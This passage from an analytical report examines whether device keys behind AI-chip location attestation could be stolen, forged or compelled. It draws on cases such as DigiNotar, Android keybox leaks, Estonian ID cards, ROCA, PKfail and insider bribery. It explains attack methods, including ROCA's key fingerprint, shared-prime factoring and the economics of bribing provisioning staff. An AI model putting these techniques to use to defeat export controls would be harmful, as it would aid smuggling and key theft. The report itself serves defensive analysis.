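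Treitz used automated proof software to show that CT can always identify who was responsible for a false certificate if the logs are honest. When users have opted in, Chrome sends some of their SCTs to a monitor at Google, which checks whether the certificates are in the logs. In Treitz's model, this kind of auditing removes the need to trust the logs.

CT would probably have shortened the DigiNotar attack considerably. The intruder would have had to submit the false Google certificate to public logs in July for it to work in a browser that enforced CT. Google could then have found it within about a day, before the mass interception began.

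### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Public logs help detect unauthorized certificates only if someone reads them. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

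Few companies were better placed than Cloudflare to notice the unauthorized certificates, since it runs its own Certificate Transparency logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits to three failures. The monitor did not send alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Cloudflare had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand and had not built good enough filters. It had also not turned on alerts for all its own domains because they were too noisy.

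Outsiders found the certificates. Someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September, and Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports sent through its official channel for security problems. The company began investigating on 3 September, after a report on a public mailing list. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted the same day, reported three certificates that were still valid, one of which had been usable for more than three months.

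Fina said that it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong address. It also told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare couldn't verify this, just as Nvidia's customers can't verify that Nvidia destroyed its copies of the H100 keys. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Microsoft's products trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's products did not.

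Even this late discovery was lucky. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require SCTs, so those programs would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had kept them out of the logs. Logs have been more useful where people check them. Treitz credits them with exposing improper certificates from Symantec, which was then a CA.

It would be harder to find people to read a log of chip certificates. Google has an obvious reason to look for false Google certificates, but a chip that doesn't exist has no owner to look for its certificate. The export authority would have to read the log itself or pay someone else to do it.

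### How far the comparison holds

Chip makers have some advantages over web CAs. A browser has to trust many companies, so the weakest of them can endanger every website. A verifier checking an Nvidia chip needs to trust only Nvidia's CAs, although having a separate CA at each factory brings back some of the same problem.

Chip makers can also count what they certify. Treitz puts the number of new web certificates at tens of millions a day, and nobody knows how many there ought to be, because people keep registering domains and renewing certificates. Chips are physical objects, and the companies that package, test and ship them all keep counts. A manufacturer that revokes the certificates of scrapped chips should find that

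valid certificates = chips shipped + chips in stock.

Suppose a plant certifies 10,000 chips in a day and later scraps 300. There should then be 9,700 valid certificates, and even one extra would need an explanation. DigiNotar's routine test worked on a similar principle and detected the intruder, but only after staff had repaired the test.

An insider could get around the count by replacing a real chip's certificate request with one from a laptop. The total would still be right, but the real chip would have no valid certificate for its own key. The manufacturer could catch this by checking an attestation from every finished chip before shipping it, preferably at a different site with different staff. Counting would not detect a copied device key, because copying a key doesn't create a certificate.

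Recovering from a breach is harder for chip makers than for websites. A website whose CA loses browsers' trust can generate a new key and get a certificate from a competitor, often within days. Replacing certificates across a whole country took longer. DigiNotar's certificates for Dutch government services were not revoked until 28 September 2011, more than three weeks after the government withdrew its trust, and most of the other public certificates were not revoked until 1 November. Fox-IT notes that the tax authority's certificates were exempt even then, because the authority had taken extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

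Browser makers have since found a gentler way to drop a large CA. Chrome and Mozilla decided to reject only Entrust certificates issued after November 2024, according to Cloudflare, and Entrust arranged to supply customers with certificates from another CA. A cut-off date suits a careless CA, but it is much less useful against an intruder who can backdate certificates, as DigiNotar's could, unless a public log records when each certificate appeared.

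The owner of an AI chip usually can't get a new certificate from a competitor, because only the manufacturer knows which public keys belong to its chips. Nor can the owner replace a key that the factory has burned into the fuses. But a breach at the CA doesn't reveal the chips' private keys, so the manufacturer could set up a new CA and certify the same public keys again without touching the chips. It would need a list of genuine public keys that the intruder could not have altered. Nvidia could use the H100 public keys it retains, but an intruder like DigiNotar's might tamper with a copy on the same network as the CA. Without a reliable list, someone might have to inspect the chips in person. If an export authority rejected the old certificates in the meantime, it would lose its location checks on every chip they covered, so it would be under pressure to keep accepting certificates it knew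 might be false.

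## How have manufacturers mishandled device keys?

An intruder broke into DigiNotar and misused its keys, but other companies have put keys at risk without any break-in. They left keys in readable files, generated them in the wrong place, relied on a flawed formula, or sold products that still contained test keys. Outsiders found most of these mistakes, often using only public keys.

### Android's leaked keyboxes

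Attestation on Android phones is the closest precedent for attestation on AI chips. A banking app, for example, can request proof that a phone is running approved software, and the bank's server then checks the phone's certificates against a Google root key. According to the Android Developers Blog (2019), makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a Google-supplied attestation key during manufacture. The key therefore existed outside the phone before installation, and the manufacturer and perhaps its contractors handled it.

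Phones share these keys in large batches for privacy, with each key originally shared by at least 100,000 phones. Someone who copies the key from one phone can therefore pass off any device as a member of the batch.

Copied attestation keys usually come from keyboxes, which are files containing the keys and their certificates that the factory loads into phones. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that many manufacturers encrypt the file so that only one phone's secure hardware can open it, which makes a stolen copy useless. But the tools that engineers use on prototypes often accept unencrypted keyboxes too, and some manufacturers or their suppliers have used these in phones they sold. Anyone who got into the file system of such a phone could copy the keys. Google forbids selling phones with unencrypted keyboxes, but it has no practical way to test every model automatically, so it relies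 partly on manufacturers' own statements and on audits.

People who have modified their phones use leaked keyboxes to make the phones look unmodified. A-SIT Plus doubts that the leaks are much use for mass fraud, because criminals would need a steady supply of working keys, and phishing is cheaper. It thinks leaked keys are most useful to someone who controls the device and can carefully manage how often each key appears. A smuggler with a server in Malaysia would be in that position.

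Google has responded mainly by revoking certificates. Each certificate used to contain the address of a revocation list, but Google found this too inflexible and now publishes a single list of revoked certificates, with reasons, that anyone can download. It also watches for keys that suddenly appear in many places, and before revoking a certificate it estimates how many legitimate phones would be affected. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* points out that those phones can lose access to services that require attestation, even though their owners have done nothing wrong. Newer phones avoid much of this problem by fetching short-lived certificates over the internet.

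Keyboxes are sold on a black market, and users report that Google often revokes them within days or a couple of weeks. Some sellers offer "VIP" keyboxes that supposedly last for months or years. A-SIT Plus advises scepticism, and many of these offers are probably scams, but a key that only a few people used would be harder for Google to notice.

An outsider who obtains a keybox can easily prove that it leaked by signing a message with the private key and checking the signature against the certificate. The certificate alone doesn't show whether the manufacturer encrypted the keybox. Google detects leaks mainly because people trade the leaked keys and use them heavily, and a smuggler with 2,000 copied chip keys would do neither. If someone discovered the theft, revocation would affect fewer devices than on Android, because each key would belong to a single chip.

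### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia's identity card contains two private keys, one for logging in to services and one for legally binding signatures. Estonians can also vote online with the card. Gemalto, whose SIM keys GCHQ had tried to steal, manufactured the card for many years. Its contract required each card's chip to generate its own keys and never release them.

In ERR News' *The Flaw in the Estonian ID Card*, a cardholder asked how anyone could be sure no other copies of the keys existed. ERR News' *Rebuttal* included an assurance that the technology made it impossible for the state to record the keys. It also opposed letting citizens generate their own keys, because the keys would then have been on a computer whose security nobody could verify.

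Certificates from the public directory revealed that Gemalto had generated some private keys for Estonian identity cards outside the chip (Parsovs, 2020, *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*). In several cases it had loaded the same private key into different people's cards, so those people could impersonate each other.

The first clue was that different cards had identical public keys. There are so many possible keys that two properly working cards should never generate the same one, but a faulty random number generator could also produce duplicates. Parsovs reported the finding in February 2017, and Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) took more than a year to confirm it, with help from the Estonian technology company Cybernetica.

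Cybernetica looked for statistical patterns in the public keys. The cards used RSA, in which the private key depends on two large secret primes and the public key contains their product, the modulus. Programs search for primes in different ways, and the method can leave a faint pattern in the moduli. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 60 million RSA key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 kinds of smart card. The differences between the patterns were small, but often large enough to show which library had produced a public key.

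The keys on 74,581 Estonian ID cards had patterns that did not match what the cards' chips would have produced. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica told Postimees, in *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, that the chance of the cards having generated those keys themselves was "microscopic". The cards were an older type that people had renewed at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. Ansper suspected that the manufacturer, Gemalto, wanted to save time, since a chip could take minutes or longer to generate a key while the cardholder waited at the counter.

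Parsovs also found that a separate manufacturing fault had put corrupted moduli into some certificates. A modulus with even one digit changed is usually no longer the product of two large primes, which can make it much easier to factor. One corrupted modulus led to the full recovery of a private key.

By the time Estonia announced the problem in May 2018, only about 12,500 of the cards were still valid, and the police revoked their certificates from 1 June. Officials knew of no misuse, according to ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*. Ansper was unsure whether any investigation could show if someone had stolen the keys. Anyone with a copy of a key could have signed documents without the card or its PIN.

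Security audits had missed the practice for five years, according to Harrik, a journalist who reported on Parsovs's doctoral thesis. Margus Arm of RIA replied that an audit checks whether a process meets its requirements, so it cannot catch a fault in the requirements themselves. That is true in general, but here the contract had the right requirement and the auditors did not notice that Gemalto was breaking it.

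Gemalto denied any breach. In September 2018 the police sued it for €152 million and said that Cybernetica's analysis showed the company must have acted knowingly, according to ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*. Gemalto (2018) said it was surprised because it had been negotiating a settlement in good faith. The two sides settled in 2021 for €2.2 million, according to University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022). That is about €30 for each affected card, which is unlikely to deter a large manufacturer. Thales, the French company which bought Gemalto, now supplies Estonia's newest cards under an eight-year agreement, as Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* reported in 2026.

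### ROCA and weak keys made on the chip

Estonia's next generation of cards did generate their own keys, but most of those keys were breakable. The cards' chips came from Infineon, a German manufacturer, and used its software library to generate RSA keys. In 2017, *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed how to calculate a private key generated by the library from the public key alone. The flaw is known as ROCA, after the paper's title.

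An ordinary program finds a prime by picking large random numbers and testing them until one passes. This is slow on a smart card, so Infineon's library built its candidates from a formula:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M).

Here M is a fixed number, the product of the first several dozen primes or more, and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a are random. A number of this form cannot be divisible by any of those primes, so the card spends less time testing candidates that aren't prime. But M is nearly as large as p, which limits the possible values of k and a. In the shortest keys, each prime is 256 bits long but contains only 99 bits of randomness.

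The formula also leaves a mark on the public key. If both primes have this form, with exponents a and b, their product N satisfies

N mod M = 65537ᵃ⁺ᵇ mod M.

A key from the library can be recognised by checking whether N mod M is a power of 65537 modulo M. If M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a product of ordinary large primes could leave any of 48 remainders, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12, so an unaffected key would pass the test one time in four. With the real M, the chance is about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴ even for the shortest keys. The test takes microseconds, and it correctly classified all of the 3 million affected keys and 1 million unaffected keys it was tried on.

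Breaking a key takes more work and relies on a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith, which can recover a whole prime from about half of its bits. An attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder of p after division by M, and uses Coppersmith's method to find the rest of p. There are far too many possible values of a to try, but the remainder gives more information than the method needs. Nemec and colleagues therefore replaced M with a smaller number made from some of the same primes, which reduced the number of guesses enough to make the attack practical.

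Breaking a 2048-bit key would have taken at most about 141 years on one processor core. The work is easy to divide among many machines, and renting them from Amazon would have cost at most about $40,000 at 2017 prices, or half that on average. A 1024-bit key would have cost at most $76 to break. Longer keys were not always safer. A 1280-bit key was harder to break than a 2048-bit one because the formula's parameters changed with key length.

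An AI chip with a flaw this serious would be well worth attacking. The chips in the Russian smuggling deal cost about $37,500 each, so a smuggler could copy a chip's key for roughly half that price, without bribing anyone or entering a factory.

Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. In a random sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 71,417 keys were vulnerable, about 55 per cent. All 4,414 keys sampled from Estonia's e-residents, foreigners who use its digital services, were also vulnerable. Ten of 41 laptop models had an affected Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can attest to the state of a computer. The manufacturer permanently embeds an identity key in each TPM, and someone who broke that key could use it to certify a false attestation key, as they could with a stolen GPU identity key.

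Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards in November 2017, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*. Cardholders could download an update that made the chip generate a new key with a different algorithm. Before the final deadline of 31 March 2018, RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* reported that 327,000 people, almost half of those affected, had done so. The police sought €300,000 from Gemalto for failing to warn them about the flaw, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*.

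ROCA complicates the case for on-chip generation. Yubico, which sells security keys containing the affected chips, had recommended that users of one encryption program generate their keys on a computer and import them, so they would have a backup. The flaw did not affect users who followed this advice, nor did it affect Gemalto's older Estonian cards. On-chip generation still gives insiders fewer chances to copy a key, but it makes every chip depend on the same code, and a mistake in that code can expose all of them.

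Official certification did not catch the mistake. Infineon's library was in products that had passed demanding security evaluations, but Infineon supplied it for certification without the source code. Nemec and colleagues, who also lacked the source code, worked out the formula from the statistical properties of keys they had generated on Infineon cards and exported. An outsider could not do this with a chip that never releases its private keys, although the public keys might still look odd.

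Švenda, who also worked on the ROCA paper, lists 26 publicly reported flaws in security hardware between 1996 and 2025. Manufacturers acting alone found three, and academics or independent companies found most of the rest. The count is biased, because academics want to publish and manufacturers may fix flaws quietly. Švenda also reports that certification has changed little since 2017. The maker of a later Estonian card would provide samples only under an agreement that barred researchers from publishing their findings.

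Poor random numbers can expose RSA keys even when the formula is sound. If two devices' keys share one prime, anyone can find it by calculating the greatest common divisor of their moduli, which is fast even for enormous numbers. For example, 77 and 91 share the factor 7, and dividing by it gives the other primes, 11 and 13. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) cites a study by Keyfactor, a certificate management company, that examined 75 million certificates in 2019 and found that 1 in 172 was vulnerable to attacks that could expose the private key. Many of the vulnerable certificates belonged to small devices such as routers and firewalls, which often have few sources of randomness when they first switch on.

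### Test keys in finished products

Engineers need keys to test a product before its real keys are ready. In 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had been sold with test keys still installed, a failure it named PKfail.

The keys belonged to Secure Boot, a feature that lets a PC start only software signed by a trusted party. Its master key is the Platform Key. The PC stores the public half, and whoever has the private half can change which software the PC trusts. According to Binarly (2024), American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware to many computer makers, had generated test Platform Keys and probably distributed them as examples. The computer makers should have replaced them with their own keys.

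Binarly was adding a feature to its firmware scanner when it found a Platform Key named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". It soon found the private half of one such key in material leaked in 2023 (Binarly, 2025). Anyone who had that private half could defeat Secure Boot on every computer that used the key, whichever company made the computer.

More than 10 per cent of the firmware in Binarly's collection had an untrusted Platform Key, according to Candid.Technology. The earliest example dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024, two months after Binarly reported the problem to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. Binarly also set up a website where anyone could check a firmware file. Users uploaded 10,095 files, and 791 of them, about 8 per cent, contained an untrusted key, according to slides from the security conference LABScon (2024). Four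 of the keys were new to Binarly, including one from the server maker Supermicro. Both figures depend on which firmware people chose to collect or upload, but they are close enough to suggest that the problem was common.

This was the easiest of the failures to detect, since computer makers publish their firmware and the warning was in the key's name. Even without that warning, an outsider could still have noticed that competing companies were using the same key. But outsiders could not tell who else had the private key until someone leaked it.

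A similar mistake could undermine attestation, although a Platform Key is not a device key. If an AI chip accepted firmware signed with a leaked test key, a smuggler could write firmware that made the chip sign false statements. A design like DICE would limit the damage, because changing the firmware changes the signing key. It would be worse if a verifier still trusted the manufacturer's test CA, since anyone with that CA's key could certify a laptop as an AI chip.

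PC owners can repair the fault. CERT/CC recommends updating the firmware and points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the Platform Key. But a key or fingerprint in a chip's fuses is much harder to change, as Binarly points out about Boot Guard, a related feature of Intel processors that depends on a value burned into the hardware.

### What a chip maker's customers could check

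Researchers could study Estonia's cards on a large scale because the state let anyone look up its citizens' certificates. They had no such source for payment cards, and Nemec and colleagues collected keys from only 13 of those, too few to tell whether the flaw affected payment cards in general. A public directory can also help attackers collect weak keys, so Estonia temporarily closed its directory during the ROCA crisis.

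A company that buys AI chips can read the certificates on its own chips, but probably not those on anyone else's. The table compares what the company could detect with what an export authority could detect if the authority's registry contained every chip's public key.

| Failure | A customer with its own chips | An authority with every public key |
|---|---|---|
| Two chips have the same key | Only if it owns both | Yes |
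| Two RSA keys share a prime | Only if it owns both chips | Yes |
| Keys come from a formula with a known flaw | Yes, if a test like the one for ROCA exists | Yes, on the same condition |
| A chip has a known test key or test certificate | Yes | Yes |
| A machine outside the chip generated the key | Sometimes for RSA, rarely for newer kinds of key | The same, but with more data |
| Someone kept a copy of the key | No, unless the copy surfaces | Only if the copy and the chip both reply |

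The authority can spot duplicate keys much more easily than a single customer can. If duplicates are scattered at random, a customer that owns a tenth of all the chips has only about a 1 per cent chance of owning both chips in a given pair. Customers could pool their lists, but competitors might not want to reveal how many chips they have.

Duplicates can also reveal a poor random number generator. As an illustration, suppose a fault limited a chip's key to 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about a trillion. An attacker who understood the fault could probably try them all on one GPU within a day or so. Among n chips, the expected number of matching pairs is about

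n² / (2 × 2⁴⁰).

Among a million chips, the expected number of duplicate pairs is slightly under 0.5, so even the authority would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a duplicate. For 100,000 chips, the chance falls to about 1 in 200. Finding no duplicates is therefore weak evidence that the keys are secure.

The statistical method that exposed Gemalto has largely stopped working. Estonia's cards have used elliptic-curve keys since 2017 or 2018, and newer security chips generally do too. An elliptic-curve private key can be almost any number below a fixed limit, so the chip doesn't need to search for primes. This rules out a flaw like ROCA, but it also removes the pattern that showed where a key was generated. If a contractor generated 74,000 such keys on a well-designed machine and never used one twice, the public keys would look exactly like those of keys generated on the chips.

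A customer would then have to rely on seeing how the factory works. Estonia's police were unusually well placed to do this, because the machines that renewed the cards stood in their own service points. But according to Postimees, an audit found that the police did not know the keys were generated outside the chips.

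## How are insiders bribed or compelled?

Gemalto seems to have generated keys for Estonian ID cards outside the cards to save time, and officials knew of no misuse. But whoever ran the machines that generated the keys may have been able to copy them, and staff who inject keys into AI chips may be able to do the same. Whether they do depends on what others offer them and who can put pressure on them.

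A careless insider means no harm but breaks a rule, for example by lending a colleague a password. A bribed insider sells access. A planted insider takes the job in order to steal. A compelled insider obeys a government, often under an order to keep it secret. Sometimes the vendor's management cooperates with a government or a smuggler, and the staff who handle the keys may just be following instructions.

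Remote work has made it easier to plant insiders. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans pose as Americans and get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. The workers' main purpose was to earn money for the North Korean government, but a remote engineer who maintained a test plant's software could do far more damage.

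### Postbank's master key

In December 2018 someone printed out the master key of Postbank, the banking division of South Africa's Post Office, at its old data centre in Pretoria. Cimpanu (2020), citing an internal security audit obtained by the Sunday Times of South Africa, reported that the bank suspected its own employees. The key was a 36-digit code, short enough to copy by hand. Anyone who had it could read and change account balances and alter the data on any of the bank's 12 million cards, according to the internal report quoted in *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen* (Schneier, 2020).

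The thieves made more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions and took over $3.2 million, mostly from people receiving government benefits. Finextra reports that nobody noticed for months. The bank expected to spend about $58 million replacing the cards, which is only about $5 a card but 18 times what the thieves took.

No single person should be able to print a bank's master key. A security researcher quoted in FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* said that such keys are normally divided among several trusted managers, so all of them would have to be corrupt for the key to be stolen. Either Postbank had not divided its key, or someone had put the parts together and left the whole key readable. The public account is based on leaked internal documents rather than a trial, so it is uncertain who stole the key and how.

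A chip maker that derives its device secrets from one master secret has the same weakness. It would also find it harder to recover from a leak, because it can't replace the fuses in chips it has already shipped, whereas Postbank could send its customers new cards.

### The AT&T bribes

The best-documented bribery case involves the American phone company AT&T, which sold phones at a discount or on instalments and locked them to its network. In mid-2012 Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, used a false name on Facebook to contact an employee at an AT&T call centre in Washington state. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, Fahd offered the employee significant sums to unlock phones secretly and to recruit colleagues. The recruits set up fake businesses with bank accounts and wrote an invoice for each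 payment to make it look like income from real work.

At first Fahd sent the bribed employees batches of serial numbers for phones that AT&T's rules did not allow them to unlock, and they unlocked the phones with their own credentials. An insider who slips extra certificate requests into a CA's queue would be doing much the same. In both cases the system works as designed, and the log records an ordinary request from an authorised user.

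The Record reports that in spring 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made this harder, and that the employees Fahd had bribed left or lost their jobs. Fahd hired a software developer and bribed more employees, who described AT&T's systems to him and installed malware that captured other employees' login details. The developer used those details to improve the malware, and Fahd could then unlock phones from Pakistan.

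After 2013, Fahd needed employees mainly to get his software inside the company and keep it working. At a chip plant, a technician might need to install a program on the server beside a tester only once, and the program could then copy keys for years. That technician would have fewer chances to get caught than the insider a manufacturer may have in mind, who copies keys every day.

Three of the recruits admitted receiving thousands of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. AT&T counted 1,900,033 fraudulently unlocked phones and put its loss at about $201.5 million, or $106 a phone. Fahd was sentenced to 12 years in prison, and the judge said he had carried on even after learning of the investigation.

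### Insiders at chip and server companies

More recent cases from the AI chip supply chain show that insiders there have access and a motive, but no one in these cases is accused of stealing attestation keys.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, lost secrets about its 2-nanometre manufacturing process to Chen Li-ming, a former employee who had left for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chip-making equipment. From August 2023, Chen asked engineers he knew at TSMC to open internal files on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with a phone. Another TSMC engineer, who had no access to the database, borrowed logins from colleagues who did not know why he wanted them. These details come from *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑*, a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

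According to WOKV, the judge said Chen's main motive was to "improve his personal work performance", because the secrets would help Tokyo Electron win TSMC's business. A security team that looked only for sudden wealth or gambling debts might therefore have missed him. The colleagues who lent their logins fit the description of careless insiders. The two who opened their laptops for an old acquaintance are harder to classify. The court sentenced them to three years and two years in prison.

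Chen got ten years, and the engineer who borrowed the logins got six. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected their appeals on 30 July 2026, making the sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). The lower court also fined Tokyo Electron 150 million Taiwan dollars ($4.8 million), Newsday reported.

Photographing a screen would also work well for stealing keys, if the keys were ever displayed. A 32-byte private key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal. At 50 keys to a screen, 40 photographs would capture 2,000 keys, and a single photograph would capture a master secret. A system that blocks USB sticks and scans outgoing email would not record any of these photographs.

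Two prosecutions concern finished servers. The replica servers that allegedly fooled inspectors in Southeast Asia were part of a much larger scheme described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

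One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of the server maker, and another was a manager in its Taiwan office. They allegedly gave their own company false documents that listed the Southeast Asian buyer as the user of the servers. The replicas were allegedly set up to deceive the manufacturer's own auditors in August 2025, before being shown to the Commerce Department. If that is true, even a strict compliance team may do little to stop a board member.

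The third defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the former Taiwan manager has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

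In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, with helping to send servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and that another 56 never left Taiwan. Sales of such servers required a strict review, and staff had to visit any customer buying more than eight. Prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. Some defendants allegedly created fake websites to get around the restrictions. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations.

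The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls this the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling. The charges are forgery and breach of trust because, according to The Korea Times, breaking the US export restrictions is not itself a crime in Taiwan. Prosecutors are asking for at most five years, half of what Chen received under laws that include the National Security Act. If someone copied device keys in a Taiwanese plant, a court might treat the keys as trade secrets vital to national security, or it might treat the copying as an ordinary breach of trust.

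### What could a smuggler afford to pay?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a smuggled chip sells in China for $10,000 more than it cost. A smuggler with 5,000 chips would then make

5,000 × $10,000 = $50 million.

A bribe of $1 million would be 2 per cent of that. By comparison, the three AT&T recruits admitted to receiving thousands of dollars. The assumed premium may be too low. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), which counts eight defendants rather than nine, puts the proceeds from the 74 servers at more than $21.2 million. That is about $286,000 a server, or $36,000 a chip if each server held eight, though some of the proceeds may have covered costs.

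The insider has to weigh the bribe against the risk. Someone who saw a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, and would pay $5 million to avoid prison and a ruined career, should want at least $1 million. Doubling the sentence might raise the bribe to $2 million, which the smuggler could still easily afford. Longer sentences are unlikely to solve the problem alone, although they might deter people who are only doing someone a favour, as some of TSMC's engineers were.

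But $50 million exaggerates what the smuggler would pay, because there are other ways to get chips into China. The most that copied keys can be worth is

profit with the keys − profit from the best alternative.

Suppose a front company and some replica servers get 90 per cent of the chips through, for a profit of $45 million. Copied keys could add at most $5 million, and bribing someone in a secure plant adds another risk of getting caught. If governments then enforced location checks and the success rate fell to 20 per cent, the profit would fall to $10 million. Copied keys that restored the old success rate would then be worth $35 million.

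Smugglers today are still in the first situation. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes alleged schemes that used legitimate-looking companies, transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) covers a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. None of these routes requires a forged attestation.

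This is a good argument against expecting smugglers to bribe provisioning staff now. It also means the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that the keys are secure, since smugglers have had almost no reason to try stealing them. They could soon have more reason, because Nvidia is requiring location software at foreign cloud companies and Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act.

The keys inside today's chips will still be in use when stricter checks begin. An insider could copy them now and find a buyer in 2028. Most smugglers probably wouldn't pay now for keys they might need in two years, but an intelligence agency might.

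### A vendor that cooperates

An intelligence agency can also buy the company instead of bribing an insider. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970 for about $5.75 million, roughly $50 million in today's money. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA owned the firm until 2018.

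The company sold many customers machines with deliberately weakened encryption, so American and German codebreakers could read their messages without stealing keys. Most employees didn't know. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he couldn't reveal the weakening because he didn't know about it. Some engineers noticed weaknesses and tried to fix them, but managers obstructed their efforts.

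Checks on individual staff would not have helped Crypto AG's customers, because most of the staff were honest and the weakness was in the product. A chip vendor could do something similar by weakening the random number generator that produces device keys. The keys would still be unique and the certificates genuine, but the vendor's partner could work out the private keys.

Nvidia would be a much harder company to use in this way. It has far more customers than Crypto AG ever had, many researchers study its products, and exposure could cost it much of its enormous business. But Crypto AG's customers included governments with their own cryptographers, and the arrangement still lasted for decades.

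### Orders from governments

Governments can also order a company to help. In 2013 the FBI was investigating a user of Lavabit, a small American email service that Edward Snowden had used. A court ordered the owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over the private keys that protected the traffic of all Lavabit's customers. Levison supplied them on paper in tiny print, and the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He then provided one and shut the service down. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not raised his objections properly in the lower court.

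Lavabit is the closest American precedent for a compelled key, but Apple's dispute with the FBI is closer to what a government might want from a chip maker. In 2016 a judge in California ordered Apple to write and sign special software to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple would have kept its signing key but used it on the government's behalf. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. A judge in New York rejected a similar request. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a court that meets in secret can also order companies to provide technical assistance with surveillance. It is uncertain whether any of these powers could be used to make a company issue false device certificates.

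Chinese law is broader. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. Huawei's lawyers have argued that Chinese law doesn't authorise orders to plant backdoors, and the intelligence law says the work must respect people's rights. The wording allows that interpretation, but a company that received an improper order would have little chance of challenging it in an independent court.

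Taiwan's published powers look narrower. Prosecutors can demand evidence from a company or, usually with a court's warrant, seize it. Phone companies must help with authorised wiretaps, and the government can requisition private property when it mobilises for war. Legislators probably did not have device keys in mind when they wrote these laws, but a prosecutor investigating a leak at a provisioning plant might well seize the server that holds the keys, and the state would then have a copy.

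How much a government order matters depends on who relies on the attestation. The US government is unlikely to force Nvidia to help smugglers, so a US export authority has more to fear from Chinese pressure on somebody in the supply chain. That could be a Chinese contractor, a Chinese citizen working abroad, or an employee of any nationality with relatives in China. Such a person might refuse any bribe but give in to this pressure. Nationality is still a poor way to identify insider threats. None of the public reports on the TSMC leak suggests that China was behind it, and the bribed AT&T staff worked in an American call centre.

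### Why China distrusts Nvidia's keys

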